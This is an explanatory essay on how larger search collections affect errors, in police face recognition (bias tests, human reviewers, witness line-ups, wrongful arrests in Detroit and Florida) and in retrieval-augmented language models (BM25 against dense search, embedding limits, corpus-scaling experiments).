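Defenders of the technology argue that large differences between groups come mostly from old or weak algorithms. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reported that the police database still used version 5.5 of Cognitec's software although the software had reached version 5.9, and that Cognitec says its upgrades since 5.5 have significantly reduced bias.

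The replacement, made by Idemia, supports the argument much more directly, because the National Physical Laboratory tested it with the same volunteers and almost the same gallery. Idemia's scores use a different scale, on which the highest wrong score was 3,051 and the lowest correct score was 3,981. Any threshold between them gave no false alarms or misses for any group.

Differences appeared when the laboratory lowered the threshold to 2,010 to produce an overall FPIR of 5%. The rate was then 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, a ratio of about three. The older algorithm's ratio at 0.80 was about 100, so the improvement is very large even allowing for how imprecise that earlier ratio is.

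A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm has "no statistically significant bias". This claim is weaker than it sounds because the volunteers included only 60 Black women, and a test of this size can fail to confirm even a threefold difference, as it did here. Also, 3,914 searches without a false alarm can't rule out an FPIR of about one in 1,300, even if every search is independent.

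The Idemia results allow a rough estimate for a gallery of 19 million, 100 times larger than the one tested. In the test, raising the threshold from 1,860 to 2,343 cut the overall FPIR from 10% to 1%. If every further 480 points or so cut it by another factor of ten, a threshold of 3,500 would give an FPIR of about 0.4% in the larger gallery, or about 100 false alarms a month if all 25,000 searches were non-mated.

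This rough extrapolation assumes good photographs and an unchanged mix of people, but it suggests that the new algorithm could handle the national database. It also means that the false alarms could return, possibly more often for some groups than others. The Home Office plans to monitor the fairness of the new service in use and allow for changes to its settings, which is sensible because the test can't establish either rate for the full database.

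### Separate thresholds and balanced galleries

Drozdowski and colleagues suggest two other remedies for future research to study. One is to vary the threshold by the groups of the people being compared. In the two-group example, group A's FPIR is 37% and B's is 9%. To bring A's down to 9%, the operator would need to cut the FMR within A from one in 10 million to one in 50 million.

This would make the system miss more members of A. With the earlier bell-curve scores for an ordinary model, their miss rate would rise from about 0.26% to 0.60%, while B's would stay at 0.26%. The two groups would then have equal rates of false matches but unequal rates of misses, the reverse of before. Which is fairer depends on what happens after each error. At an airport gate, a false match might let the wrong person through and a miss causes a delay, whereas in a police search a false match can make an innocent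 person a suspect.

Separate thresholds also require assigning each person to a group. Software may assign the wrong group when an image is blurred, and some people don't fit the categories. In the police test, 24 of the 401 volunteers were in a "Mixed and Other" category, for which the laboratory reported no separate error rates. Some people would also object on principle to requiring stronger evidence for a match with one race than with another.

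The other remedy is to balance the gallery, perhaps with synthetic faces. Adding 4 million synthetic members of B to the example would give both groups an FPIR of about 39%, more than quadrupling B's rate and slightly raising A's. If the software discards every match with a synthetic face, the false matches with real people remain as unequal as before.

Removing 4 million real members of A would work better because it would return both groups to 5.4%, but the system could then no longer find the people removed. Drozdowski and colleagues recognise this general conflict between overall accuracy and equality between groups. Balance also doesn't guarantee equality, since some of the largest gaps appeared in the police test, which used a balanced gallery.

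The settings for any remedy apply only to a particular algorithm and gallery. Essex Police said they would set their live face recognition system to 0.6 or above so that false positives would be equitable across groups. A campaign group pointed out that this figure came from a test of NEC's algorithm, while Essex was using Corsight's, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

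## Whether human reviewers catch the closer look-alikes

Police often answer worries about false matches by saying that a search result is only a lead. They say that a person reviews the candidates, investigators look for other evidence, and officers don't arrest anyone on the software's match alone. If people reliably rejected the wrong candidates, a larger gallery would take up some of the reviewers' time but do little harm.

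As the gallery grows, the strangers at the top of the candidate list look more like the person police want. A strong resemblance can fool both software and people, so the reviewer's job gets harder as the software makes more mistakes.

### Trained reviewers

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, published the first test of people on candidate lists from a working system. Commercial software built each list by picking the eight faces closest to a passport applicant's from more than a million Australian passport photographs. In half the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-scoring face with an earlier photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to find the applicant or say that the applicant wasn't there.

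Passport officers who checked such lists as part of their daily work were right 48.1% of the time, compared with 47.6% for untrained students and members of the public. Rejecting every list would have scored 50% but caught no fraudsters. Years of service made no difference. Seven specialist examiners did much better, at 69.1%, mainly because they picked fewer wrong faces, though they missed about as many applicants as everyone else did.

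White and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the size of the database. In an earlier study, people made errors on about 30% of arrays of ten faces assembled from a much smaller set. The passport photographs were also taken years apart, which makes matching harder, but that can't explain why people did so badly on lists that didn't include the applicant. White and colleagues didn't vary the size of the database, however, so this is a comparison between different experiments.

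One of their side results fits the explanation, though. People did slightly worse on white applicants (48.1% correct) than on others (52.3%), whereas similar studies usually find more errors on faces of a different ethnicity from the viewer's. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had many more white faces to pick a close look-alike from. If that is the reason, a gallery's composition affects human reviewers as well as the algorithm.

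Real reviewers may do worse than these figures suggest. By one estimate, only about one passport application in 400 is fraudulent, and people tend to miss things they rarely see. But individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%, so an agency could improve a lot by testing its staff and giving this work to the highest scorers.

The software in that test is now old, and a better algorithm doesn't necessarily make the reviewer's task easier. Argueta and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Clothier and colleagues, who compared lists from older matchers with lists from newer ones based on deep learning. With the newer lists, people picked the right person less often when that person was on the list, and rejected the list less often when the person wasn't on it. The newer algorithms were also better at finding look-alikes.

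This complicates the engineering view but doesn't refute it, because a better algorithm puts the right person on the list more often, so the whole system may still find more culprits. A better algorithm can also support a threshold that keeps look-alikes off the list altogether, as Idemia's did in the National Physical Laboratory's test with good photographs. The problem is worst when police use an accurate algorithm with no threshold, because the reviewer then always gets a full list of very similar strangers.

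The length of the list also affects how well reviewers do. Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, found that lists of 100 faces led to more false alarms, fewer correct picks and lower confidence for both experienced reviewers and beginners. People who got the answer right usually did so quickly, while those who searched without success tended to end up guessing. Lengthening the list as the gallery grows helps keep the right person on it, but reviewers' errors on longer lists cancel some of that benefit.

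Good evidence also supports human review. Noyes (2025), in *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage*, reports that 61 examiners and 39 professional teams outperformed untrained people even when one of the two faces wore a mask. UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) describes a test on which combining a single examiner's answers with those of the best algorithm produced a perfect score, which neither had achieved alone.

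In the UNSW result, the researchers combined the human and system judgments themselves. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, instead showed people the system's decision and let them make the final one. This made people more accurate, but still less accurate than the system alone. They often failed to correct its errors, even on pairs of faces that people usually find easy, and they overruled many of its correct decisions. An agency would probably get more from an examiner who judges the faces independently than from one whose job is to approve the system's choice.

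### Witnesses and the size of the gallery

After a reviewer chooses a candidate, police may show that person's photograph to a witness in a line-up. Argueta and colleagues ran the first experiment on whether the witness is more likely to pick an innocent person when that person came from a larger gallery.

In the experiment, 104 people recruited at the University of Notre Dame acted as witnesses. Each witness studied a photograph of a man who stood in for the culprit, then sorted eight more photographs into those of him and those of other men. After a minute's break, they saw six photographs, one at a time, and said whether each showed him. Everyone did this for six culprits.

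Five of the six photographs were fillers, which are photographs of men known to be innocent, and these stayed the same for each culprit. The sixth was either a different photograph of the culprit or the closest wrong face that ArcFace found in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 images. The similarity scores in the table are cosines averaged over the culprits.

| Sixth photograph | Similarity to the culprit | Witness picked the sixth photograph | Picked a filler | Picked nobody | Average confidence in a pick (1 to 10) |
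|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The culprit | – | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% | 7.5 |
| Best wrong face from 500 | 0.18 | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% | 5.8 |
| Best wrong face from 5,000 | 0.25 | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% | 5.4 |
| Best wrong face from 24,000 | 0.41 | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% | 6.2 |

With the two smaller galleries, witnesses picked the innocent man from the search hardly more often than they picked each filler, which was about 6% or 7% of the time. With the largest gallery, they picked him in a fifth of line-ups, more than twice as often as the average filler. They also picked somebody from these line-ups almost as often as from line-ups that included the culprit.

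Witnesses picked the culprit 54.9% of the time, 6.7 times as often as they picked the look-alike from the smallest gallery but only 2.7 times as often as the one from the largest. If police think there is a 10% chance that their candidate is the culprit, a witness's pick would raise that to about 43% with the smallest gallery and 23% with the largest. In both cases, a detective who treats the pick as confirmation would be wrong more often than not.

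Argueta and colleagues also conclude that larger galleries make witnesses more confident in their wrong picks, but the evidence is weak. Confidence was higher with 24,000 images than with 5,000, but the difference between 24,000 and 500 was small enough to be due to chance. The confidence averages also include picks of fillers, which made up two-thirds of all picks with the largest gallery, so the experiment doesn't show that witnesses were more confident in the closer look-alike.

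The main result also has limits, because the experiment used only eight culprits, all Black men, and its witnesses were students. Only six look-alikes came from the largest gallery, and about 17 people saw each of them, so one or two striking resemblances could account for much of the effect. The researchers tested that gallery only in the second half of the experiment, after replacing two of the culprits.

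The largest gallery also came from a later release of the MORPH photographs than the other two, and its look-alikes were closer than its size would predict. If the scores of wrong matches followed a bell curve, the highest should rise about 60% as much from 5,000 images to 24,000 as it did from 500 to 5,000. In the experiment, it rose more than twice as much. The difference could be due to chance or to something about the newer release, such as a man enrolled under two identities.

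The experiment makes it likely that closer look-alikes mislead more witnesses, but it doesn't show how quickly the risk grows with the gallery. It also left out the examiner who would normally choose from the candidates. Argueta and colleagues doubt that an examiner would change the conclusion, because all the top candidates become more similar as a gallery grows. They are probably right that the risk would still grow, but an examiner who rejected even half of the look-alikes would halve the number that reach a witness.

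Galleries in use are far larger than any in the experiment. Michigan's had about 49 million images in 2019, roughly 2,000 times as many as the largest one tested. Argueta and colleagues cite an estimate that public databases in the United States hold images of 117 million Americans, and a figure of more than 70 billion images from Clearview AI, a company that sells face search to police. They expect the closest wrong match from such a gallery to be practically a double of the person in the probe. They found no study in their review of the research that had tested witnesses with such a face.

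### From a search to an arrest

In October 2018, a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a shop in Detroit. *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (King, 2023) traces how the theft led police to Robert Williams, who had nothing to do with it. Williams's lawyers hired King, a face recognition researcher who was later one of Argueta's co-authors.

An analyst at the Michigan State Police used two algorithms to search the state's 49 million images, which included current and expired driving licences. The system returned 243 candidates from each algorithm, apparently regardless of score, so the analyst had 486 photographs to consider. An expired licence photograph of Williams was ninth on one list, and he wasn't on the other. His newer licence photograph was also in the gallery but appeared on neither list. The analyst also tried an FBI system, which returned no candidates.

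The probe image was very poor. King estimates that the thief's eyes were only 17 to 20 pixels apart, and the cap, his hair or the camera angle hid much of his head. The analyst nevertheless judged that the eyes, nose, mouth, cheeks and facial hair were consistent with Williams's. A supervisor received only the two photographs, not the other candidates, and approved the match within four minutes. The report sent to Detroit warned in capital letters that it was only an investigative lead, not probable cause for an arrest.

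Detroit police then showed a line-up to a security contractor who had seen the thief only in the same footage. The contractor picked Williams. Police arrested him in January 2020 in front of his wife and daughters and held him for 30 hours, according to *Williams v. City of Detroit* by the ACLU, the civil liberties group that represented him.

An analyst, a supervisor and a witness had all agreed on Williams, but all three were comparing his photograph with the same bad footage. If he happened to resemble the thief in that footage, they were all likely to make the same mistake.

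The second Detroit case had a real eyewitness. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), a man told police in January 2023 that he had spent part of the day with a woman he didn't know and that a gunman had then stolen his car. A search with petrol-station footage of the woman produced 73 candidates. An investigator chose one, Porcha Woodruff, and two colleagues agreed. The victim then picked an old photograph of Woodruff from a line-up and said he was sure.

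Police arrested Woodruff about two weeks later. She was eight months pregnant, and the detective saw at once that Woodruff couldn't be the woman in the footage. But the detective believed she couldn't disregard a valid warrant, and Woodruff spent 10 hours in jail, according to Michigan Public (2025). The court dismissed the charges in March.

A more recent lawsuit concerns a Florida man named Dillon, whom police accused of trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's. According to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, he told police he had been more than 300 miles away, but they relied on a face match. Waagmeester (2026), in *Florida law enforcement relied too heavily on AI, falsely arrested a suspect*, dates the match to 2023 and the arrest to eight months later, so police had plenty of time to check his alibi. A person's whereabouts don't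 depend on their appearance, so checking them is especially useful when a match comes from a large gallery. A gallery that covers a whole country contains many look-alikes who were nowhere near the crime.

CBS News counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in recent years. Argueta and colleagues list nine in which a witness picked the wrong person from a line-up, including all three of these cases. We can't calculate an error rate from these counts without the number of searches and correct arrests, and some wrongful arrests probably never become public.

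These cases also don't prove that gallery size was to blame. With the same settings, Michigan's analyst would also have received 243 candidates from each algorithm in a gallery of 50,000. But the ninth-best match out of 50,000 would probably have looked less like the thief than the ninth-best out of 49 million, and the analyst might have rejected it.

A larger gallery can also contain evidence against a match if it holds several photographs of the same person. King argues that the absence of Williams's newer photograph from both lists should have made the analyst suspicious. Argueta and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bhatta and colleagues that supports this. The study suggests that if a candidate's other photographs don't rank near the top, the person in the probe may not be in the gallery. Software could make this check automatically, though only for candidates with more than one photograph.

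### What counts as checking a lead

Detroit police later called their own work on the Williams case "shoddy", according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). McConvey (2026) similarly blames the failures in Florida on police who treated candidates as probable cause instead of leads to investigate, in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*. On this account, the technology is acceptable and the officers didn't follow the rules.

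That is a fair description of the Williams case, where the warning was on the report and detectives ignored it. But a safeguard that officers often ignore can't reliably make up for a larger gallery. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) cites a Washington Post investigation which found that officers routinely arrested the most likely match without investigating first. Guariglia's organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wants to ban police use of the technology, but the finding comes from the newspaper.

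The Woodruff case is harder to explain as carelessness with a lead. Three people reviewed the match, the victim confirmed it, and a prosecutor and a magistrate approved the warrant. When Woodruff sued the detective, the ACLU argued in a brief that the face search had tainted the investigation (ACLU, *Woodruff v. Oliver*, 2024). The judge called the arrest "troubling for many reasons" but dismissed the case because Woodruff's lawyer hadn't shown that the detective lacked probable cause. Her lawyer planned to appeal, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

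Detroit's 2024 settlement with Williams now requires city police to have independent and reliable evidence linking a suspect to the crime before they make an arrest based on a face search. It also requires training for officers on the technology's dangers and an audit of cases since 2017 in which police used the technology to get a warrant.

Indiana's law, which took effect in 2026, applies earlier in an investigation. Police who have identified a suspect by face recognition "may not conduct a lineup unless there is other evidence" that the suspect committed the crime. Guidelines from the American Psychological Association also recommend having evidence against a person before putting them in a lineup. Argueta and colleagues think such a law might have prevented many of the known wrongful arrests.

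Their own results suggest why requiring other evidence before a line-up could help. With the largest gallery, a witness's pick raised a 10% chance of guilt to only 23%. If other evidence had first raised the chance to 50%, the same pick would raise it to about 73%. Guilt would still be uncertain, but the line-up would add to other evidence instead of replacing it. The drawback is that police may lose some culprits when a face match is all they have, and they can't use a line-up to rule out a candidate early.

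Argueta and colleagues know of no jurisdiction that changes how police run or interpret a line-up according to how many images they searched, so a candidate from 500 photographs is treated the same as one from 70 billion. Whether look-alikes are caught will also depend largely on what courts accept as evidence beyond the face match. The detective in the Woodruff case checked Woodruff's criminal history before asking for a warrant, but almost every look-alike in a gallery of custody photographs has a police record.

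## Whether a larger corpus helps or harms retrieval-augmented models

A growing corpus has more chances to help than a growing police gallery, because a new document can answer many questions, while a new photograph is the right answer only to searches for one person. The corpus can also do harm in more ways. In RAG, the language model receives only the top few passages, so a new document can displace the one that contains the answer. If the new document is wrong, the model may repeat the mistake.

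### Two ways to rank documents

Lexical search, such as BM25, scores a document by the words it shares with the query. A shared word counts for more if few other documents contain it and if it appears often in this one, and for less if the document is long. A page that uses only the word "spectacles" gets no credit for the word "glasses" in a query, even if the page answers the question.

Dense search compares embeddings, so it can match different words with similar meanings. But it has to fit each passage into one vector of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. BM25 in effect uses a vector with one number for every word in the vocabulary, and researchers call it sparse because nearly all of those numbers are zero.

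A larger corpus makes both keyword search and dense search less selective. A project name that appears in one document out of 1,000 may appear in hundreds out of 500,000, so it no longer identifies the right one. In dense search, some new documents are closer to the query than the document that answers it.

### Why dense search gets crowded

*The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2020) proved that the chance of a wrong document outranking the right one rises with the number of documents and falls with the number of dimensions in the vectors. The effect of the number of documents follows from the same multiplication as for faces, with the right document's score as the threshold.

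The second half is geometry. Cosine similarity ignores length, so every vector can be treated as a point on a sphere. Put the query at the north pole, and let the right document lie at an angle θ from it. Any document closer to the pole outranks the right one, and the points that are closer form a cap. If documents are scattered evenly over the sphere, the chance *p* that a given wrong document lands in the cap is the cap's share of the surface:

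*p* = ½ *I*(sin²θ; (*k* − 1)/2, ½)

Here *k* is the number of dimensions and *I* is the regularised incomplete beta function, which takes values between 0 and 1. For a fixed angle, *p* shrinks very fast as *k* grows, because nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to the equator.

Suppose the right document has a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the query, and the wrong documents are spread uniformly at random over the sphere of possible embeddings. A wrong document outranks the right one if it falls in the cap of points closer to the query. That cap covers a quarter of the sphere in three dimensions, about one part in 11,000 in 50 dimensions, and about one part in 20 million in 100 dimensions. In a corpus of a million documents, about 90 wrong ones would outrank the right one in 50 dimensions, but in 100 dimensions there would be only about a 5% chance that any did.

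Reimers and Gurevych measured far more errors than this calculation predicts. The calculation implies that a real system with 768 dimensions should hardly ever fail, because it assumes that text vectors are scattered evenly. Real text vectors crowd into a narrow cone, so wrong documents lie much closer to the query.

### Right answers that nobody labelled

They measured this on MS MARCO, a set of real Bing queries with passages from the web. They started with little more than the 7,433 passages labelled as relevant to 6,980 queries, then added random passages until the index held all 8.8 million. A query scores 100 if its labelled passage comes first, 50 if second, 33 if third and so on, and zero if the passage falls outside the top ten. The table gives the average scores.

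| Passages in the index | BM25 | Dense, ordinary training, 768 dimensions | Dense, hard negatives, 128 dimensions | Dense, hard negatives, 768 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 79.9 | 89.0 | 90.3 | 91.5 |
| 100,000 | 63.9 | 71.1 | 77.9 | 79.4 |
| 1 million | 40.1 | 42.2 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| 8.8 million | 17.6 | 17.3 | 27.3 | 28.6 |

Engineers add hard negatives, which are wrong passages that look right, to the training data so that the network learns to distinguish them from correct passages. When trained without them, dense search led BM25 by nine points in the smallest index but no longer led in the largest. When trained with them, it stayed ahead, but its advantage shrank as the index grew. It made 42.5% as many errors as BM25 at 10,000 passages and 86.7% as many at 8.8 million.

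The number of dimensions mattered less than the paper's title suggests. In the full index, going from 128 dimensions to 768 gained about one point, while hard negatives gained eleven. *Does Generative Retrieval Overcome the Limitations of Dense Retrieval?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers one reason why training matters so much. A dense retriever learns to pick the right document out of a small batch of *K* candidates, but in use it has to pick it out of all *N* documents. The paper shows that this mismatch grows with log(*N*/*K*), minus a correction for how engineers choose the incorrect candidates for each batch. Hard negatives do not always help, however. In one of the paper's tests, filling half of each batch with them cut the share of questions with the right document in first place from 52.4% to 39.5%.

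The steep fall in the table is also partly due to the test counting right answers as wrong. Most MS MARCO queries have only one labelled passage, although other passages often answer them just as well. An index of 10,000 passages rarely contains one of these unlabelled answers, but the full index often does. If the system ranks one of them first and the labelled passage second, its score for that query drops from 100 to 50, even though the user got a good answer. NIST had a similar problem when its database listed one person under two identities.

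Reimers and Gurevych separated the two causes by building an index of the labelled passages plus strings of random letters and spaces. A random string can't answer anything, so ranking one above the labelled passage is a real error. BM25 made no such errors, even with 100 million strings, because random letters almost never spell a query's words. The best dense model ranked a random string above the labelled passage for 2.1% of queries when the index held 100,000 strings and 7.0% when it held 100 million.

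So dense search gets worse as the corpus grows, and it can rank gibberish above the answer. But a thousandfold increase in strings raised the errors only a little more than threefold. If every query had been equally at risk, nearly all would have failed at 100 million strings. The errors must be concentrated on queries whose right passage already scores poorly, much as false face matches are concentrated on blurred probes. We can't tell from this test how much of the fall on MS MARCO was real, because passages on the same topic are easier to mistake for the answer than random letters are.

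A variant of the test used DPR, a dense retriever that encodes a page's title along with its text. With 100 million random strings under random titles, DPR ranked a string above the right passage for 0.5% of questions. When the random strings had the titles of real Wikipedia articles, the rate was 12.1%. A corpus that fills up with well-titled pages with no useful content could cause the same kind of error.

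### Result sets that an embedding cannot return

Crowding concerns one right document at a time. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) examines whether, when a question has several right documents, any query vector could rank exactly those documents at the top.

Suppose that for every possible group of *k* documents out of *n*, some query should return that group, with each member scoring at least 2γ more than any outsider. Two queries that point in almost the same direction rank documents almost identically, so queries for different groups have to lie at least 2γ apart. Only a limited number of points that far apart fit on a sphere in *d* dimensions, at most (1 + 1/γ)^*d*. The number of groups, written C(*n*, *k*), can't exceed this, which gives a minimum number of dimensions:

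*d* ≥ log C(*n*, *k*) / log(1 + 1/γ)

With γ at 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly standard, embeddings need at least 52 dimensions to return any ten documents out of a million, and at least 425 to return any 100. For a billion documents, the minimums are 81 and 713. The minimum therefore grows slowly with the size of the corpus, but almost in proportion to the number of documents returned. Embeddings for web-scale search usually have fewer than 1,000 dimensions.

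This is a minimum, and the real requirement is higher. Weller and colleagues also tried a best case, in which they ignored language altogether and adjusted the vectors directly until every pair of documents had a query that returned it. For 100 documents the formula requires four dimensions, but they needed more than 18. They fitted a curve to such results and extended it to the sizes of real embeddings:

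| Dimensions | Largest corpus in which every pair can be returned |
|---|---|
| 512 | 500,000 |
| 768 | 1.7 million |
| 1,024 | 4 million |
| 3,072 | 107 million |
| 4,096 | 250 million |

These are long extrapolations from small experiments. The limits also matter only if somebody searches for the missing pairs. Four million documents form about eight trillion pairs, and nobody will want most of them. Weller and colleagues reply that search is moving towards queries that join unrelated documents, such as "novels from 1849 or George Sand novels", and that test sets contain too few of these queries to reveal the problem.

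The LIMIT test set contains 50,000 short descriptions of people and what they like, with queries such as "who likes apples?". Each query has two right answers. The leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the right documents into their top 100, while BM25 was almost perfect. This is little evidence about the effect of corpus growth, because the models also failed on a version with only 46 documents. Vectors of 12 dimensions are enough for those 46, so the models' failure must come from how they learned to encode text rather than from too few dimensions.

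Adding dimensions has limited value on ordinary queries. Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval*, trained models of many sizes with embeddings from 32 to more than 28,000 dimensions. Their error measure followed a power law, *A*/*D*^α + δ, where *D* is the number of dimensions and δ is the error that remains however large *D* gets. For one family of models, most of the improvement came below 256 dimensions and very little above 1,024. On legal questions and searches for scientific papers, which differed from the training data, the results were less predictable, and some models got worse with more dimensions.

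This result and Weller's limits measure different things, although they seem to conflict. Killingback and colleagues averaged over typical queries, and their main measure is how well a model separates the right passage from 256 random ones. An embedding can do that very well and still fail on unusual combinations, or in a corpus with thousands of similar but wrong passages.

### When the new documents contain answers

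Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Less LLM, More Documents*, make the strongest case that a larger corpus helps. They split 264 million English web pages into 12 parts of about 22 million each and added them to the corpus one at a time. For each question, a dense search found ten documents, a second model reranked passages from them, and a language model received the best eight passages. They tested five Qwen3 language models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched a reference answer on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries.

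| Documents | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 million | 23.7 | 28.5 | 30.2 | 32.5 |
| 44 million | 28.3 | 32.3 | 33.4 | 34.7 |
| 88 million | 29.9 | 34.4 | 35.6 | 37.1 |
| 264 million | 31.3 | 34.9 | 35.8 | 37.7 |

With twice the corpus, the 4-billion-parameter model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model using the smaller corpus. The same was true on a set of trivia questions, while a third set required three times the corpus. The larger model kept its lead when both used the same corpus, so a larger corpus can substitute for a larger model only if the larger model's corpus doesn't grow too. The smallest model needed six to ten times the corpus to match the next size up.

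Ning and colleagues traced the improvement to coverage, which they define as the share of questions for which at least one of the eight passages contains a correct answer. Coverage generally rose with the corpus, while the models' success at using the answers they were given stayed about the same. This measure slightly overstates how often the passages are useful, because a short answer such as a year can appear in a passage that doesn't support it.

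The gains shrank quickly as the corpus grew. The first 22 million documents let the models answer 16% to 21% of the questions in the Natural Questions benchmark that they had got wrong without retrieval. The second 22 million added only 3% to 4%. After four or five parts of this size, the gain from each further part was usually too small to distinguish from chance, and some scores dipped slightly.

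Earlier work also found that more stored text improved performance. Ning and colleagues cite RETRO and Atlas, which combined language models with large stores of text, and a 2024 study in which Shao and colleagues used a datastore of a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). But these studies mostly tested general knowledge using broad collections of text, where a popular fact appears on thousands of pages. A fact in a company's internal files, by contrast, may appear in only one of them.

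### When the evidence stays the same

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BM25 Wins at Scale*, tested that situation with a fictional company's synthetic files, such as wiki pages, chats, emails and tickets. The smallest version had 1,144 documents, which included all the evidence for 500 questions and several hundred traps, such as documents on the right subject with the wrong date or decision. They then added other company documents in 27 steps, without writing new answers into them, until there were 511,959, almost 450 times as many.

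The same language model answered the questions throughout. Its score is the average share of required facts in its answers, and an answer that is wrong overall scores zero. BM25 and dense search each gave it five passages. The third system, the file agent, had no search index, so the model looked through folders, searched for exact strings and opened files, much as coding agents do. It could take up to 80 steps per question.

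| Documents | BM25 | Dense search | File agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,144 | 74.7 | 58.1 | 77.4 |
| 6,980 | 70.1 | 51.0 | 69.9 |
| 42,587 | 61.2 | 40.7 | 58.9 |
| 131,876 | 55.2 | 36.0 | 50.9 |
| 511,959 | 50.5 | 29.9 | 30.7 |

All three systems got much worse as the corpus grew, although every answer they had found in the small corpus was still in the large one. BM25 lost a little under three points each time the corpus doubled. The file agent started level with BM25 but lost 20 points in the last fourfold increase alone.

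The agent understood documents well but had trouble finding them. In a sample of 150 questions on the full corpus, it found at least one relevant document for only 39%, compared with 72% for BM25. When it found one, it scored 86 to BM25's 74. Its string search returned at most 30 matching files, without ranking them by relevance. This is enough when 20 files contain a word, but it makes the search nearly useless when 5,000 do. The agent also ran out of steps on 31% of questions on the full corpus, but its accuracy fell even on the questions it finished.

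Wang and colleagues then gave the agent BM25 as its search tool. On the same 150 questions with the full corpus, it scored 69.4, compared with 36.9 for the file agent and 54.8 for BM25 alone, and it used about a ninth of the file agent's tokens. This supports the engineering view, since changing the tool recovered most of what the file agent had lost. But the agent with BM25 still scored lower than it had on the small corpus, where it reached 90.1.

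They also tried methods that use a model to extract a graph of people, things and relations from the corpus beforehand. The best of these, HippoRAG 2, scored 41.0 at 131,876 documents, well below BM25. They couldn't run LightRAG on more than 2,254 documents with the resources available, and they estimate that one running copy would need about four years to index the whole corpus.

*BM25 Wins at Scale* is right about its own corpus but doesn't establish a general rule. Its questions contain the exact names and terms in the documents, and its traps resemble the answers in meaning, so both favour word matching. The dense system also used a small embedding model. On MS MARCO, dense search with hard negatives still outperformed BM25 at 8.8 million passages, 17 times the number of documents in Wang's largest corpus.

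A newer design kept its accuracy roughly level as the corpus grew. *From Delivery to Stateful Exploration* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes IndexAct, which lets an agent narrow down a set of documents before reading any of them. The agent might search for a certain name, get 4,000 matches, add a place and a phrase to narrow them to 12, and only then open some. It can also save a set and combine it with another later. Kim and colleagues expanded the corpus from about 100,000 documents to 800,000 while keeping the same 100 difficult questions and their evidence. IndexAct's accuracy stayed between 70% and 74%, while that of an agent searching the raw files declined.

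The counts appear to improve the agent's accuracy, which fell from 74% to 62% on 100 questions when Kim and colleagues told it only whether a set was empty. A count lets the agent notice that a search term has become too common in a larger corpus, and add another condition.

An eightfold increase is a fairly mild test, though. BM25 lost nine points in Wang's experiment over a similar range, from 66,932 documents to 511,959. Kim and colleagues added general web pages, which are probably easier to exclude than more files from the same company. With only 100 questions, a small decline could go unnoticed.

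The effect of a larger corpus also depends on what the system indexes. In *M-RAG*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a short description of each piece of evidence, and searched the descriptions instead of the text. When the corpus grew from one document to all the documents in a benchmark, this system kept 88.8% of its score on questions about long stories, while ordinary search over fixed-length passages kept 54.7%. Both scores were low to begin with, and the corpus was far smaller than in the other experiments.

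### Coverage gained minus answers displaced

These experiments seem to contradict one another mainly because they added different things.

| What the researchers added | Could it contain right answers? | Growth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random MS MARCO passages | Yes, but the test usually counted them as wrong | 10,000 to 8.8 million | Best dense score fell from 91.5 to 28.6 |
| Random letters | No | 100,000 to 100 million | Errors rose from 2.1% to 7.0% |
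| Web pages | Yes, and the test counted them as right | 22 million to 264 million | 4-billion model rose from 28.5% to 34.9% |
| Company files around fixed evidence | Not by design | 1,144 to 511,959 | BM25 fell from 74.7 to 50.5 |
| Web pages around fixed evidence | Not by design | 100,000 to 800,000 | IndexAct stayed at 70% to 74% |

A simple account covers all of them. Let *G* be the share of questions for which growth brings an answer into the retrieved passages where there was none before. Let *D* be the share for which growth pushes the answer out. The model answers correctly with probability *u* when the passages contain the answer, and with probability *v* when they don't and it has to rely on memory or luck. If *u* and *v* stay the same, then:

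change in accuracy = (*G* − *D*) × (*u* − *v*)

Wang and colleagues held *G* near zero, so they measured almost only displacement. Ning and colleagues let both *G* and displacement vary, and their coverage figure is already the net result because it counts only answers that reach the final eight passages. An operator can't use either experiment to predict what will happen to a different corpus without knowing how many user questions currently have no answer in that corpus and how many of those the new documents would answer.

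Suppose that a system retrieves the answer for 600 of 1,000 questions, and that *u* is 80% and *v* is 20%. It gets 560 right on average. A new batch of documents brings in answers to 100 more questions but displaces the answers to 60 others. The system now gets 584 right on average, and the operator reports an improvement. But the model no longer has a good source for those 60 questions, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show the loss to the people who asked them.

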